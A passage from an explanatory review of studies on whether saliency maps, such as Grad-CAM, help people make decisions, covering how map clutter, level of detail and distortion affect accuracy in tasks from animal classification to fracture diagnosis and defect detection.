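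The researchers then estimated each map's complexity by how well JPEG, a standard image format, could compress it. For huskies and wolves, simpler maps were strongly associated with better predictions. The results for leaves were inconclusive, and complexity could not explain why every method failed on the foxes.

This is some evidence that clutter makes maps less useful, but it doesn't test minimality. A soft Grad-CAM blob compresses well even if it covers many unnecessary pixels, while a few scattered pixels that the classifier needed may compress poorly. A snowy background is also a large, continuous area, so coarse maps may have had an advantage in that task.

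The similarity of the evidence for the two classes was a better predictor. Colin and colleagues took the regions each method marked as important and used a program that approximates human judgement to measure how alike they looked. The more similar the regions, the less useful the maps were, and similarity was high for every method on the foxes. There were only three tasks, so other differences between the tasks could have contributed. But the result fits Müller's explanation, since knowing where to look doesn't help much when both animals look alike there.

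One remedy is to add information about what the model found in the marked area, for example by showing similar images from the training data. In all six studies of such combinations that Müller reviewed, people did better than with ordinary maps. She warns that researchers often design such comparisons to show off a new method.

### Changing only the map

None of these experiments isolated the effect of minimality on decisions, which would require changing only how many unnecessary features a map marks. Comparing Grad-CAM with the plain gradient changes the scores, the level of detail and the clutter at once.

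In the chess study, players chose better moves with one saliency method but worse moves with two others, which marked either too many positions or too few. This suggests that marking too much or too little can harm decisions. But the methods also gave the positions different scores, so the amount of marking may not be the only cause.

Famiglini and colleagues (2024) varied the level of detail in saliency maps shown to radiologists. More experienced radiologists diagnosed fractures more accurately with fine-grained maps than with coarse ones. A finer map can mark less unnecessary bone, and it also shows more precisely where the evidence lies. Either could explain the improvement.

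Other experiments deliberately distorted the maps. Chu and colleagues (2020) asked people to estimate ages from photographs of faces and found no difference in their accuracy with normal and distorted maps. A distorted map can create the same false impression as a visual artefact, so this is a fairly direct test of whether such an impression affects decisions. However, it covers only one task, in which people already know where to look and the hard part is estimating an age from wrinkles.

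The result was different in a visual quality-control task that Müller and colleagues studied in 2024. Participants had to find defects, and the researchers simulated the explanations instead of computing them from a model. Misplaced highlights made people perform worse than they did with no explanation, and did more damage than any other kind of system error. This design isolates the effect of a false map better than a comparison of saliency methods can. However, a misplaced highlight both leaves the defect unmarked and marks a wrong place, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm an extra false mark would do on a map that also marks the defect.
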